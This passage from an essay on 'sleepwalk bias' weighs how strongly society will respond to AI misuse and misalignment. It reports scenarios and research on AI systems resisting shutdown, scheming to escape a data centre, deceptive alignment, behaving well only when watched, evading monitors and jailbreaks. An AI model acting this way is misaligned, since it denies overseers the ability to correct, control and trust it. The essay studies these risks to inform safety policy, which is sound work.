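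EPA's ecologists also underestimated the response, having thought international cooperation would be very hard to get. In September 1987, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to cut the use of CFCs, and later amendments required a phase-out. The ozone layer should recover over most of the world by about 2040 and over Antarctica by about 2066. In a NASA-led simulation published in 2009, two thirds of the world's ozone disappeared by 2065 without controls. Like CDC's projection, this is an estimate of something nobody observed, but it rests on chemistry that scientists can test in a laboratory, and there is no comparable theory of how the world's computers would have failed.

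EPA's ecologists had made the same judgement about global warming, and were much closer to the truth there. They applied one view of international cooperation to both dangers and were badly wrong about one of them, which fits Schubert's guess that forecasters distinguish too little between such cases.

### Disasters that nobody stopped

Disasters count against sleepwalk bias only where forecasters wrongly expected people to prevent them. Forecasters who never noticed the danger made a different mistake.

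The outbreak of the First World War involved both mistakes. Sir Arthur Nicolson, the most senior official in the British Foreign Office, missed the danger in May 1914, when he wrote that he had not seen such calm waters since he arrived there. The danger was easier to see after the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand on 28 June, but the historian Niall Ferguson found that bond prices in London barely moved until the last week of July. Investors had some reason for calm. The great powers had settled crises over Morocco in 1906 and 1911, and a conference of ambassadors in London had helped to contain the Balkan wars of 1912 and 1913. The British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, proposed another conference on 26 July, but Germany declined. Anyone who stayed calm because the diplomats had always managed before had the opposite of sleepwalk bias. We cannot tell from bond prices how many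 investors reasoned this way and how many were not paying attention.

Before the First World War, Norman Angell argued in *The Great Illusion* (1910) that conquest would not pay even for the winner, and he hoped that governments would learn this in time. People often remember the book as a prediction that there would be no war, which is the same confusion as with the CDC's forecast, in reverse.

In the financial crisis of 2008, forecasters' most common mistake was to underestimate the danger. Ben Bernanke, the chairman of the US Federal Reserve, told Congress in March 2007 that the damage from risky mortgages seemed likely to be contained. In April 2008 the International Monetary Fund projected that the world economy would grow by 3.8% in 2009, but it shrank slightly. Neither expected a catastrophe, so these are not cases of forecasters predicting a disaster that others then averted.

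The collapse of the bank Lehman Brothers is a better example of the opposite bias, overestimating the response to a danger. The Federal Reserve had helped to rescue Bear Stearns, a smaller investment bank, in March 2008, and many investors expected a similar rescue for Lehman. When Lehman went bankrupt on 15 September without one, panic spread to money market funds, which savers had treated as almost as safe as cash. Governments then intervened on an enormous scale, and US unemployment peaked at 10%, compared with about 25% in the Great Depression. Anyone who predicted a second Great Depression that autumn was too pessimistic and had underestimated what governments would do.

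Climate change is harder to classify because it is still under way. Governments have done too little to stop it. In 1992 the industrialised countries agreed to aim to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000, but many missed the target. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than 60% since 1990. Anyone who took the 1992 aim as a forecast overestimated the response. But many climate scientists have long published scenarios in which little is done, so the weak response should not have surprised their readers.

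Some parts of the response to climate change have been stronger than experts expected. The International Energy Agency underestimated the growth of solar power year after year in its main scenarios. The agency stresses that these scenarios are not forecasts, because they count mainly existing and announced policies, but many readers used them as forecasts. In 2025 the UN Environment Programme estimated that existing policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming this century, down from an estimated 3–3.5°C when countries adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015. The response has been too weak to prevent serious harm, but stronger than a forecaster in 2015 would have predicted by assuming that policies would not change.

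### Why a list of examples cannot settle the question

Anyone can extend such a list with examples that favor their own view. Schubert chose forecasts of disasters that did not happen, and his critics chose disasters that did. The list is also skewed because people remember failed prophecies of doom and real catastrophes but forget sensible forecasts of problems that officials quietly solved. Newspapers prefer the worst of several scenarios, as the Ebola projections show, so the best-known forecasts are likely to be gloomier than the average one.

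Even with a fair sample, a forecast that proves too high may have overlooked the response or overestimated the danger. Let $G$ be the harm if nobody responds and $m$ the share of it that the response removes, and write $\hat{G}$ and $\hat{m}$ for the forecaster's estimates of them. Then

$$\frac{\text{forecast harm}}{\text{actual harm}} = \frac{\hat{G}}{G} \times \frac{1-\hat{m}}{1-m}$$

Suppose a forecaster who assumes no response predicts 20 times as many cases as actually occur. If the response prevented 95% of cases, the forecaster estimated the danger correctly. If it prevented 80%, there would have been only 5 times as many cases without it, so the forecaster overestimated the danger by a factor of 4. We can't tell which is true from the final count alone.

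### A test that could settle it

Researchers can avoid part of this problem by scoring forecasts of the response separately from forecasts of the harm. They can check whether a government signed a treaty or closed the schools without knowing how many Liberians would have died if no one had acted, which nobody can observe. Sleepwalk bias concerns forecasts of how much people will act, and these are as easy to check as election forecasts. The British lockdown survey is a small test of this kind.

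A full test would start with a rule for choosing forecasts, such as including every warning of a large-scale disaster in a fixed set of official reports and journals over 50 years. Researchers would apply the rule before looking at the outcomes, and would record each forecast's date and the response it assumed. They would score warnings and predictions separately, because a warning is wrong only if people do nothing and the harm still doesn't occur. They would then compare the expected action with the actual action, checking as carefully for forecasters who expected too much action as for those who expected too little.

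*Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic* (Chretien, Riley and George, 2015) reviewed 66 published modelling studies and found 22 models that forecast the number of cases assuming no further response. Of these, 18 overestimated it. Errors grew by 29% for each extra week forecast ahead, and were 90% lower in forecasts that included some limit on growth, even an unexplained one. This is good evidence that no-response projections make poor predictions, but weak evidence that the modellers were biased, because many of them may have known that a response was coming. The 22 models also describe a single epidemic, so they are closer to one observation than to 22.

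COVID-19 researchers went further with conditional forecasts. From December 2020, several teams in the United States projected cases and deaths under scenarios that specified, for example, how the virus would change. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* covers nearly 1.8 million of these projections. The scenarios stayed close to reality for 22 weeks on average, until new variants made them inaccurate. During those weeks, researchers could test the models separately from the teams' guesses about the future.

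In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Zeke Hausfather and colleagues (2020) compared 17 projections of global warming published between 1970 and 2007 with the warming that followed. Ten matched it, and 14 did when the researchers replaced the modellers' assumptions about greenhouse gases and other influences on the climate with what really happened. Some of the misses therefore came from wrong assumptions about emissions, which depend on what people do, rather than from errors in the physics. One well-known projection from 1988 overestimated warming partly because it assumed too much growth in CFCs and similar gases, which the Montreal Protocol then restricted.

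Each of these studies covers one kind of danger, while Schubert's claim is about the average across many. Suppose forecasters underestimated the response 60% of the time and overestimated it otherwise. Researchers would need about 200 independent forecasts to have an 80% chance of distinguishing this from an even split.

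## Whether AI forecasts assume an inattentive society

Writers on AI have been forecasting society's response to its dangers for years, and events have already tested some of these forecasts. The writers often treat three questions as one: whether people will react, whether they will react in time, and whether the reaction will work.

A response lowers the risk only if people react to the danger, react in time, and do something that works. Suppose there is a 90% chance that people react and a 60% chance that they are in time if they do, and a timely reaction would remove half the risk. The expected mitigation share is then 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 27%. A forecaster who assumes that nobody will react puts the share at zero, which is 27 points too low. A forecaster who concludes from the 90% chance of a reaction that 90% of the risk will go away is 63 points too high.

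### Will people react?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave a pessimistic answer in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He began with a 1968 psychology experiment in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Of the students who were alone, 75% responded to the smoke, but only 10% did when they sat with two actors who pretended not to care. People in a group look to one another for signs of alarm while trying to appear calm, so everyone sees calm faces and does nothing.

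Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm breaks this deadlock, even though it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, because when it rings everyone learns at once that they can leave without looking foolish. He argued that artificial general intelligence would have no such alarm, since people could always dispute what each sign meant. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quoted his conclusion that people who wait for one will at best act too late to help much, and on average will not act until it is essentially over.

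Marius Hobbhahn's *The next decades might be wild* (2022) imagines people noticing AI disasters and then forgetting them. In its 2030s, hackers steal a drug company's AI model and publish it, and someone uses it to make a pathogen that kills about 1,000 people. Within a week the public has moved on, and no major law follows. An AI assistant tries to found a cult that will free it from its data centre. A medical AI resists being switched off until people destroy the whole facility. News of such incidents lasts a few days, like news of an oil spill or a cryptocurrency scam. People forget the deliberate attack as quickly as the rogue systems, so in this story the public reaction would not change whether misuse or misalignment ranks first.

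Schubert found the story implausible. An oil spill upsets people, but they understand oil spills, and one spill does not normally make them expect many more. The harm in Hobbhahn's story comes from a new, poorly understood technology that grows more powerful every year, so Schubert expected much greater alarm.

His argument depends on how much people learn from an incident. After fifty years with about one large oil spill a year, one more hardly changes anyone's estimate of the rate. Nobody has a record like that for AI systems that resist being switched off, so the first case could change people's expectations a lot. But the effect should weaken with repetition. In Hobbhahn's 2030s, strange incidents are common, and people may have got used to them as they have to oil spills. Schubert's objection is therefore most convincing for the first few incidents, unless later ones are clearly worse.

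In November 2023 Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting, called the premise behind such stories the "assumption of an inattentive humanity". He meant the usually unstated idea that society will overlook the dangers of AI and fail to regulate it seriously unless a small community of safety researchers intervenes.

Barnett thought events of the previous months had disproved this. President Biden had signed an executive order on AI safety, and the British government had held an international summit. Many leading AI scientists had signed a statement that AI might cause human extinction, and an open letter had called for a pause in building larger models. Congress had held a hearing and was discussing legislation. All this happened while AI was still fairly harmless and had little effect on the economy. Barnett inferred from the timing that impressive new language models had prompted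 most of this response, more than campaigning by safety researchers had.

He gave three reasons for expecting the attention to last. People think ahead and often rely on well-informed experts. AI will improve noticeably over several years, which gives people time to study failures in weaker systems before stronger ones arrive. And people naturally care about not being killed by AI.

Events support Barnett's view that people would react, since governments and scientists responded before AI had done anything comparable to the attack in Hobbhahn's story. The scientists' statement probably also served partly as a fire alarm, by making it more respectable to talk about extinction. But the signs of general intelligence remain as open to dispute as Yudkowsky expected. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) note in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that AI company chiefs predict a century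 of progress within a few years. They also report that, in their own tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents produced.

### A forecast for 2035

Barnett also asked Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, which policies governments would still fail to adopt. Habryka named any system of tests that could withstand "deceptive alignment", in which an AI system behaves well during testing to hide its real aims. Barnett disagreed, giving a 60–90% probability that the United States would adopt AI safety regulations before 2035 with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models.

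He listed several methods that such rules might require:

- testing the model rigorously in a simulation
- altering its weights to make it "drunk" and then questioning it
- using a separate AI model as a lie detector
- examining the model's internal workings for hidden motives
- making many slightly different copies, in the hope that an honest one will expose the others

Barnett did not claim that any of these was foolproof. If deception proved very hard to detect, he expected the evidence to accumulate and regulators to adapt. A reader pointed out that Britain's new AI Safety Institute was already planning tests for deception, although nobody had yet observed deceptive alignment. That supports Barnett's view that governments can think ahead, but the institute's research did not oblige any company to act.

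Some of the government action he cited did not last. President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. The Stimson Center's *The Uncertain Future of AI Regulation in a Second Trump Term* said Trump was likely to restore parts of it. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years, but Congress later dropped the ban. The order was good evidence that a government was paying attention, but weaker evidence of a lasting fall in risk, because a new president could cancel it even if AI had not become any safer.

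One relevant question has closed on Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events. *Will the US regulate AI development by end of 2025?* covered whether the country would pass a law or issue an executive order meant to make it illegal for leading AI companies to publish models with dangerous capabilities. It resolved "no". The result counts against forecasts of tough national rules within about two years of Barnett's post, but his own forecast allowed eleven years.

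Traders on Manifold have been much more confident about the long run. In February 2026 they gave an 82% chance that the US would have rules with mechanisms for uncovering AI deception before 2035, which is inside Barnett's range. In May they gave only 26% to a broader question with a much shorter deadline, *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order in 2026?*, which could resolve yes with just one new safety requirement on private companies that develop or use AI. In June, a thinly traded question about binding national rules for models about as good at hacking or biology as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, *Will the US enact AI regulation for all Mythos+ models in 2026?*, stood at 35%.

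These markets are small, and whether a rule is "sensible" is a matter of judgement, so people could dispute how the 2035 question resolves. The date matters more for ranking risks. If the greatest danger comes in 2029, a rule adopted in 2034 would make Barnett's forecast correct but would come five years too late.

### Will they react in time?

In a 2011 debate, Yudkowsky described a small team in a basement building an AI system that would learn to improve itself and become far more capable than people within weeks or hours. Nobody outside the basement would have had a reason to react. Barnett argued that this scenario, taken literally, had become very unlikely because companies were releasing increasingly powerful systems on a large scale. If he is right, Schubert's first condition for sleepwalking, that a catastrophe happens too fast for people to react, is less likely to apply.

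People can still misjudge a gradual approach. Yudkowsky cites Wilbur Wright, who told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away and flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, three years before he produced one. Progress depends on the people who know most, so everyone else may misjudge it even more than Wright and Fermi did. Both examples are famous mistakes, and Yudkowsky grants that other people said "decades" and were right, but he argues that the two situations felt the same at the time.

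Some people hope that a *warning shot*, an incident short of catastrophe that shows a larger danger is real, will settle such doubts early enough. Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, argued against this in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022), using COVID-19 as a test case. Gain-of-function research can make viruses more contagious or deadly in order to study them. Soares thought a ban on this research should be far easier to win than restraint on AI, because only a few researchers wanted it to continue, while enormous economic interests push AI forward. Yet he wrote that campaigners had achieved "approximately nothing" after a pandemic that killed tens of millions of people.

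A stronger reaction came in May 2025, when President Trump ordered an end to US funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China, and a suspension of other federally funded work of this kind until new rules were ready. Soares had treated the test as over too soon. But the order came more than five years after the pandemic began and covered only US funding, so it is weak evidence that governments will react quickly or together.

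Readers of Soares's post listed dangers that governments had acted on sensibly, or at least forcefully, including Y2K, terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and asteroids. One reader in Britain had concluded from the pandemic that policy was easy to influence. Another wrote that a government can be competent at one task and hopeless at an easier one, so a single failure over COVID-19 proves little. A defender of Soares replied that AI is harder than any of these problems, so governments would have to do better than they ever have.

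Holly Elmore, founder of the campaign group PauseAI US, also warns against waiting for a disaster. In *The myth of AI "warning shots" as cavalry* she imagines an AI system that controls machines in intensive care units and kills several thousand patients because it calculates that this will reduce costs and suffering. The hospitals discover the deaths separately. One blames a power cut and another a faulty software update, and a bereaved family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the true cause, much of the public has lost interest or does not believe them. People who later hear of a similar case worry less because they have heard such a story before.

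According to Elmore, a warning shot works only if people already know what evidence would confirm the danger, they quickly recognise that the event provides it, and the event points to a suitable next step. ChatGPT met these conditions for her because she knew enough about language and computing to see what a talking machine implied. She left her job in another field and founded PauseAI US within months.

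Her example of a failure is an Anthropic experiment in which researchers observed deceptive alignment. She says safety researchers had agreed beforehand that such a finding would be grounds for shutting everything down, but when it came, they argued about whether it was really what they had meant. If her account is right, they overestimated their own response, which is the opposite of sleepwalk bias.

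Elmore concludes that campaigners must prepare the public before an incident happens. Some of her readers connected this with political science research on "focusing events", sudden shocks that push a problem up the political agenda, and suggested having detailed proposals ready for one. A reader of Soares's post says campaigners usually allow six to ten years to get an important law passed, which is a reason to start early. On that timeline, a campaign that began from nothing after an incident in 2027 would get its law passed between 2033 and 2037.

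### Will the reaction work?

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, listed ten reasons to expect advanced AI to end in ruin. Schubert noticed that nine concerned the nature of AI systems and only one concerned society's response. Bensinger replied that he intended this. In his view, the argument rests on strong claims about two technical and strategic problems, alignment (preventing misalignment) and deployment (using powerful AI safely while keeping everyone else from causing a catastrophe with it). He thinks the rest of the argument needs only weak claims about society.

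One of his weak claims, meaning those that assume little, is that if fifty large companies could use dangerous AI, at least one would. If each company independently has only a 5% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.95^{50}$, or about 92%. A forecaster can reach that figure without having a low opinion of companies in general. But if governments limited the technology to five companies, the chance would fall to about 23%. The claim is weak only if governments fail to limit the number of companies, and expecting them to fail is itself a forecast about society.

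Bensinger accepts that people may panic and ban some kinds of AI. He thinks this might delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by five years, or twenty with amazing luck, and that it would still probably bring catastrophe if it arrived in 2055 instead of 2035. A critic asked how anyone can be confident of disaster if the outcome depends on the response and nobody knows what the response will be.

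The answer depends on how much a strong response would achieve. Suppose the gross risk is 90% and the chance of a strong response could be anywhere from 20% to 80%.

| A strong response removes | Residual risk if it has a 20% chance | Residual risk if it has an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the risk | 88% | 83% |
| 80% of the risk | 76% | 32% |

In the top row, someone can be very unsure what governments will do and still be fairly sure of disaster, but this isn't possible in the bottom row. Bensinger's confidence is therefore consistent with his uncertainty about society's response only if he is right that even a strong response would achieve little. He agrees that there is a tension, and calls uncertainty about the response one of his largest reasons for hope.

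Yudkowsky said in 2021 that only an effort on the scale of the Second World War would start to gain significant time, and that the world would end before anyone made an effort close to that size. He later became somewhat more hopeful about how much a given effort could achieve, but not about how hard governments would try. A single company makes the machines that print advanced chips, so he thought cooperation on the scale of the First World War might be enough to control the chip supply.

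A reader of Bensinger's reply suggested making forecasts conditional on each level of response. These would make it much easier to see where Bensinger and Barnett disagree. Barnett accepted that normal regulation would fail if alignment were hard enough, but he saw no strong evidence that it is that hard.

Barnett worried that governments would respond with rushed, badly designed rules, and cited the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 as an example. Congress passed it to stop piracy, but it made breaking digital locks illegal even for people who infringed no copyright, and critics say it discouraged research on cryptography. He also thought regulation might leave some problems unsolved, especially long-term drift in the values of future AI systems. He advised people to stop campaigning for regulation in general and work on the problems that society would not solve by default.

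Hobbhahn's scenario also includes this kind of failure. Although the incidents are forgotten, the public in the scenario's 2030s demands AI regulation as strongly as it demanded bank regulation after 2008. Governments pass laws that improve their approval ratings but achieve almost nothing, partly because they fear losing tax revenue from AI. Barnett was right that the scenario underrates public attention, but that does not make its weak laws less plausible.

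Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect existing institutions to do much more to manage AI's dangers. In an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argued that AI is a "normal technology" like electricity or the internet, with large effects that are spread over decades. Factories took nearly forty years to gain much from electric power because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. Narayanan and Kapoor think most of AI's dangers will come from its use, so slow adoption gives governments time to regulate new uses as they appear. After the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced new curbs such as automatic trading halts.

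Their main defence against catastrophe is *resilience*, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source. They opposed drastic measures based on fear of superintelligence and thought people could keep control of AI without them. But in *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor and colleagues, 2025), they agreed with those who expect much faster change that alignment remains unsolved, so safety cannot depend on a model's training alone. Both groups also supported independent audits and rules requiring developers to disclose more.

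By November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues had changed their emphasis. They still held that people and organisations change too slowly for AI to transform society as fast as its capabilities grow, but they now wrote that adapting to AI would require "dramatic institutional change" and called resilience the most neglected defence. On this view, institutions can remove much of the risk only if somebody reforms them first.

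The argument from slow adoption is also stronger for some dangers than for others. If a hospital takes ten years to install an AI system, regulators have that long to write rules for it. But a criminal can use AI to attack the hospital without waiting for the hospital to adopt it, and the hospital may be just as slow to install better defences.

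## Why misuse or misalignment might draw the stronger response

Slow adoption protects people from some AI dangers more than from others. To rank misuse and misalignment, a forecaster has to look for other differences like this and judge which risk the response will reduce by the larger fraction.

The five conditions in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* can serve as a checklist. A danger may arrive too fast, be hard to see, fail to hold people's attention, set people against one another, or be technically harder to address than they expected.

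### Speed

Misuse usually leaves people some time to respond after it starts, but a sudden takeover by a misaligned system might not. The philosophers Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that society therefore has more influence over misuse than over such a takeover. Whether someone misuses a powerful system depends on who has access to it, what other resources they have, what they want and who is watching them. Laws and institutions can affect all of these. But if a company releases a system that aims to disempower humanity and is able to, society can no longer constrain it.

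That last step is true by assumption, because a system that society could stop would not be powerful enough. It also concerns only what happens after release. Before then, the company can test the system and the government can forbid its release, as with a system that criminals might misuse. So the argument shows that misuse offers an extra chance to respond. Suppose checks before release remove half of each risk, and the response after release removes half of the remaining misuse risk but none of the remaining misalignment risk. The mitigation share is then 75% for misuse and 50% for misalignment.

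The gap is smaller if a takeover would be gradual. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe how competition could push people to hand more and more control to AI until they could not get it back. Society could step in at many points, so they think social conditions matter a great deal here too. If half of the misalignment risk is gradual and meets the same response as misuse, misalignment's share rises to 62.5%.

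Misuse can also be fast. Arresting someone who has released a contagious virus does not stop the virus. But governments could still act against it, as Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, points out in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026). They could order people to stay at home, as they did during the COVID-19 pandemic, and prepare now by improving early detection and speeding up vaccine development.

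### Whether people can see the danger

Misuse of AI usually leaves victims who complain, and the police can look for the culprit. Small attacks also tend to come before large ones. Barak notes that cyberattacks by individuals, criminal gangs and governments are commonplace, which gives defenders constant practice. Biological, chemical and nuclear attacks are very rare, so defenders have far less experience with them.

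A small attack may not lead to timely action, though. In June 1994 members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve gas sarin in Matsumoto and killed eight people. The police suspected a local man whose wife was one of the victims. Nine months later the cult released sarin on the Tokyo subway and killed more than a dozen people.

Some misusers also try to avoid detection. Spies do not want a company to notice they have stolen its secrets, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung worry that a small group could use a very powerful AI system to take control covertly.

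Misalignment often appears first inside the developer's own systems. The developer has records of what its model did and can often repeat the test, whereas detectives have to rely on the evidence a criminal left behind. The organisation running the system can also act at once. The UK AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests after AI agents misbehaved in one, and tightened its security before resuming.

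Barak thinks there would be warning signs if AI were heading toward a takeover. In his view, current models' failures are still related to the task. A model may follow a request literally and miss its purpose, or break an obvious rule to finish, but it does not generally pretend to do the task while secretly pursuing an unrelated aim. He doubts that this is because models are too weak to scheme, since an OpenAI model had already disproved an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry, and a summary of its reasoning ran to 125 pages.

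### Faults that stay hidden

The main objection to relying on developers is that they can fix only the faults they find. A company has good reason to remove behaviour that embarrasses it or annoys its customers. But if a more dangerous fault shows no outward sign, it stays in place, and people worry less because there are fewer incidents.

A model might have 100 equally dangerous faults, of which 80 are visible and 20 are hidden. Suppose the company trains the model until 72 of the visible faults no longer appear. If the training removed all 72, 28 faults remain and the mitigation share is 72%. But the training may have taught the model to behave well only when someone is likely to notice. If half of the 72 faults were hidden in this way rather than removed, 64 faults remain and the mitigation share is only 36%. The company sees eight faults in both cases.

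Barak acknowledges that some people think current models already scheme and are too good at it for anyone to notice. He also expects tests for scheming to become harder as models get better at understanding their situation. He recommends monitoring models throughout their training, so that developers can catch scheming early, while a model is still bad at it.

In *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, Barnett was sceptical of a related worry, that superficial tests would quickly reassure people. This was partly because he expected researchers to build misaligned models on purpose and show how hard it is to catch them deceiving people. Such experiments could keep regulators alert even if the products on sale seemed to behave well.

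Both answers require people to keep track of what models are doing. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, found that the most advanced models are becoming harder to oversee, in some respects faster than the researchers had expected. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that AI companies moved quickly to lock systems down after that summer's incidents, but that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with AI's capabilities.

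Misuse can involve hidden faults too, such as a gap in a model's safeguards that only one gang knows about. But each time the gang exploits the gap, it risks revealing it. A misaligned system that waits for a good opportunity might reveal nothing until it is too late to reverse the harm.

### Attention

Even a visible danger may fail to hold people's attention. Misuse makes a familiar story, with a villain and victims, and psychology experiments suggest that people react more strongly to intentional harm. Many people may also find misalignment hard to take seriously. A reader of AI researcher David Krueger's post *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy* complained that newcomers often assume AI would cause human extinction because somebody wanted it to, and keep assuming this however often the reader tells them otherwise.

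Science fiction may have prepared the public better than this suggests. In *Want to win the AGI race?* (2023), Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that science fiction had taught everyone to fear rogue AI and that the media love to attack technology companies. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began behaving strangely that year, the story reached the front page of the *New York Times*. Aschenbrenner had despaired in February 2020 because society seemed to be ignoring COVID-19, but America locked down a few weeks later. He expected the response to advanced AI to be just as intense, and probably just as badly managed.

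A villain can also draw attention away from the technology. Once the police arrest a hacker, people may feel the problem is over, although other criminals can still use the same AI model. When a misaligned system causes harm, there is no hacker to arrest, so people are more likely to blame the company that built it. Krueger fears that calling such an event an accident would excuse the company. But another of his readers pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing.

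The response may depend as much on whether the harm is physical or virtual as on whether misuse or misalignment caused it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that governments often regulate physical environments more strictly than virtual ones, so they think the spread of AI-controlled robots might provoke a stronger response. A robot that injures someone in the street would probably get more attention than a program that deletes files, whether or not a criminal was controlling the robot.

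### Who gains from acting

A company has a direct interest in fixing an AI system that ignores its instructions, because unreliable products are hard to sell. Aschenbrenner doubted that a company could deploy a powerful future model across the economy if it could not stop the model from breaking the law. He also thought the public would want a firmer answer than "probably not" when it asked whether the system would go haywire. Unsolved alignment problems could then be the main obstacle to a company's profits. He thought a solution would be extremely valuable even if this happened in only half of possible futures.

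Few organisations can afford to build the most advanced models, so changes at a handful of companies could remove much of the risk from misalignment. Misuse involves many more people. If a model has 100 million users and one in a million wants to cause a catastrophe, somebody has to stop 100 people, and it may be hard to tell them from the other users.

Misuse also largely harms people other than the AI's developer. Barak makes this point about insecure software, which costs its developer nothing until someone exploits it, and even then other people often bear the cost. Similarly, if a criminal uses a chatbot to help rob a bank, the bank loses the money. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung add that companies can charge more for an AI system that does what its users want, even if this weakens the protection against misuse. But companies still have some reason to prevent misuse, since it can lead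 to lawsuits, bad publicity and stricter rules.

Commercial incentives to prevent misalignment have limits too. They apply mainly to faults that customers would notice, and competition can weaken them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warn that a race between companies or countries encourages reckless development. Aschenbrenner suggested that companies might keep their best alignment methods secret to stay ahead of rivals. One company's progress on alignment would then do little to make other companies' systems safer, and a careless competitor could still release a dangerous one.

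With misuse, the conflict depends on who the misuser is. Almost every government wants to keep biological weapons away from terrorists, and police forces and public health agencies already work on this. These institutions help much less when the misuser is the government itself. Barak worries that officials could use AI to conduct mass surveillance or go after political opponents, while courts and legislatures adapt more slowly. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that a dictator could force a company's engineers to adapt an AI system for seizing power.

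The mitigation share for misuse as a whole may therefore be smaller than the share for terrorism alone. Suppose terrorists and governments each account for half of the gross risk from misuse. If the response removes 90% of the risk from terrorists and 10% of the risk from governments, it removes 50% of the total.

### Technical difficulty

A common view in AI safety is that misuse is an easier problem than misalignment because society already has many of the tools it needs. Governments try to stop bioterrorists, security specialists protect important computer systems, and AI can help both. Alignment may require solving fundamental problems in machine learning and even philosophy, and people have worked on it for years without finding a solution.

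Physical obstacles also make some kinds of misuse harder. Someone who wants to build a biological weapon needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and must avoid detection while using them. Barak thinks this protection is weaker for biological weapons than for nuclear ones, because many more people could get the necessary equipment. He wants companies that make DNA to order to screen more carefully for dangerous requests. He sees an AI model's refusal to answer as a way to gain time to build such defences, since he does not expect anyone to block access to the information forever.

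The safeguards within AI models are improving. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) reports that the institute's testers took about 40 times longer to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way of getting round a model's safety rules, in one generation of models than in the previous one. The time rose from minutes to several hours. But the testers still got round the safeguards of every system they examined. A few hours' work may deter a casual user, but it won't deter a group prepared to spend months planning an attack.

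Alignment becomes harder as models improve, because people become less able to check the models' work. Aschenbrenner gives the example of a model that writes 100,000 lines of code too complicated for humans to understand. He thought the problem was solvable, but in 2023 he did not think companies were on track to solve it.

Barak is more optimistic, though not certain of success. He expects misalignment either to grow or to shrink as AI systems help build their successors. If each generation has 90% as much misalignment as the one before, about 35% of the original amount remains after ten generations. At 110%, it grows to about 2.6 times the original amount. Barak believes that companies can make misalignment shrink through investment and careful work, without new discoveries. But small differences compound, as they did in the Ebola projections, so the mitigation share is hard to estimate.

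### How one response affects the other

Work on alignment can make misuse more dangerous. As Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung explain, a malicious user needs a system that does what it is told. Someone who wants to set up a dictatorship cannot carry out a long plan with an AI system that keeps pursuing its own aims. Many alignment methods give people finer control over a model's behaviour, including people with bad intentions. The researchers who developed *constitutional AI*, in which an AI model provides feedback that human raters would otherwise give, acknowledged that their method could make it easier to train harmful systems.

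Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung do not think this tradeoff is inevitable. In principle, a system aligned with everyone's interests would refuse to help one group dominate another, but people could use alignment methods to retrain it. Developers want to be able to correct a system whose goals turn out to be wrong, and a thief could use the same ability to give it worse goals. Removing that ability would make the system harder to misuse but leave its developers unable to fix their mistakes.

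The tradeoff can change which risk ranks first. In the invented example at the start, the response left a 2% risk from misuse and a 3% risk from misalignment. Suppose better alignment methods cut the misalignment risk to 2% but raised the misuse risk to 2.5%. Misuse would now rank first, although the two risks together would be smaller than before.

Restrictions companies impose to stop misuse can also hinder defenders. If an AI model refuses every question about breaking into computers, a hospital technician cannot use it to find weaknesses before a criminal does. Barak expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, partly because it could give small organisations the round-the-clock security staff they cannot afford now. He therefore wants at least as much effort in cybersecurity to go into equipping defenders as into blocking attackers. He also worries that keeping advanced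 AI in a few hands would help those people seize power.

Publishing a model's weights raises similar problems. It lets more people misuse the model and makes it harder to ensure that everyone runs it safely. But Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that it also lets independent researchers with little money study alignment, and that it may prevent a few companies from gaining too much power. They do not think anyone can yet say whether these benefits outweigh the risks for the most powerful models.

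Many other measures reduce both risks. Ngo argues in *Reframing AGI Threat Models* that a company that tries hard to prevent misuse will also do much of the work needed to prevent misalignment. For example, many of the tools for monitoring what users do with an AI system can also monitor what the system does. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect that social measures will often reduce both risks too. They suggest slowing the race between developers, requiring independent risk assessments before release and making it clearer who is liable for harm.

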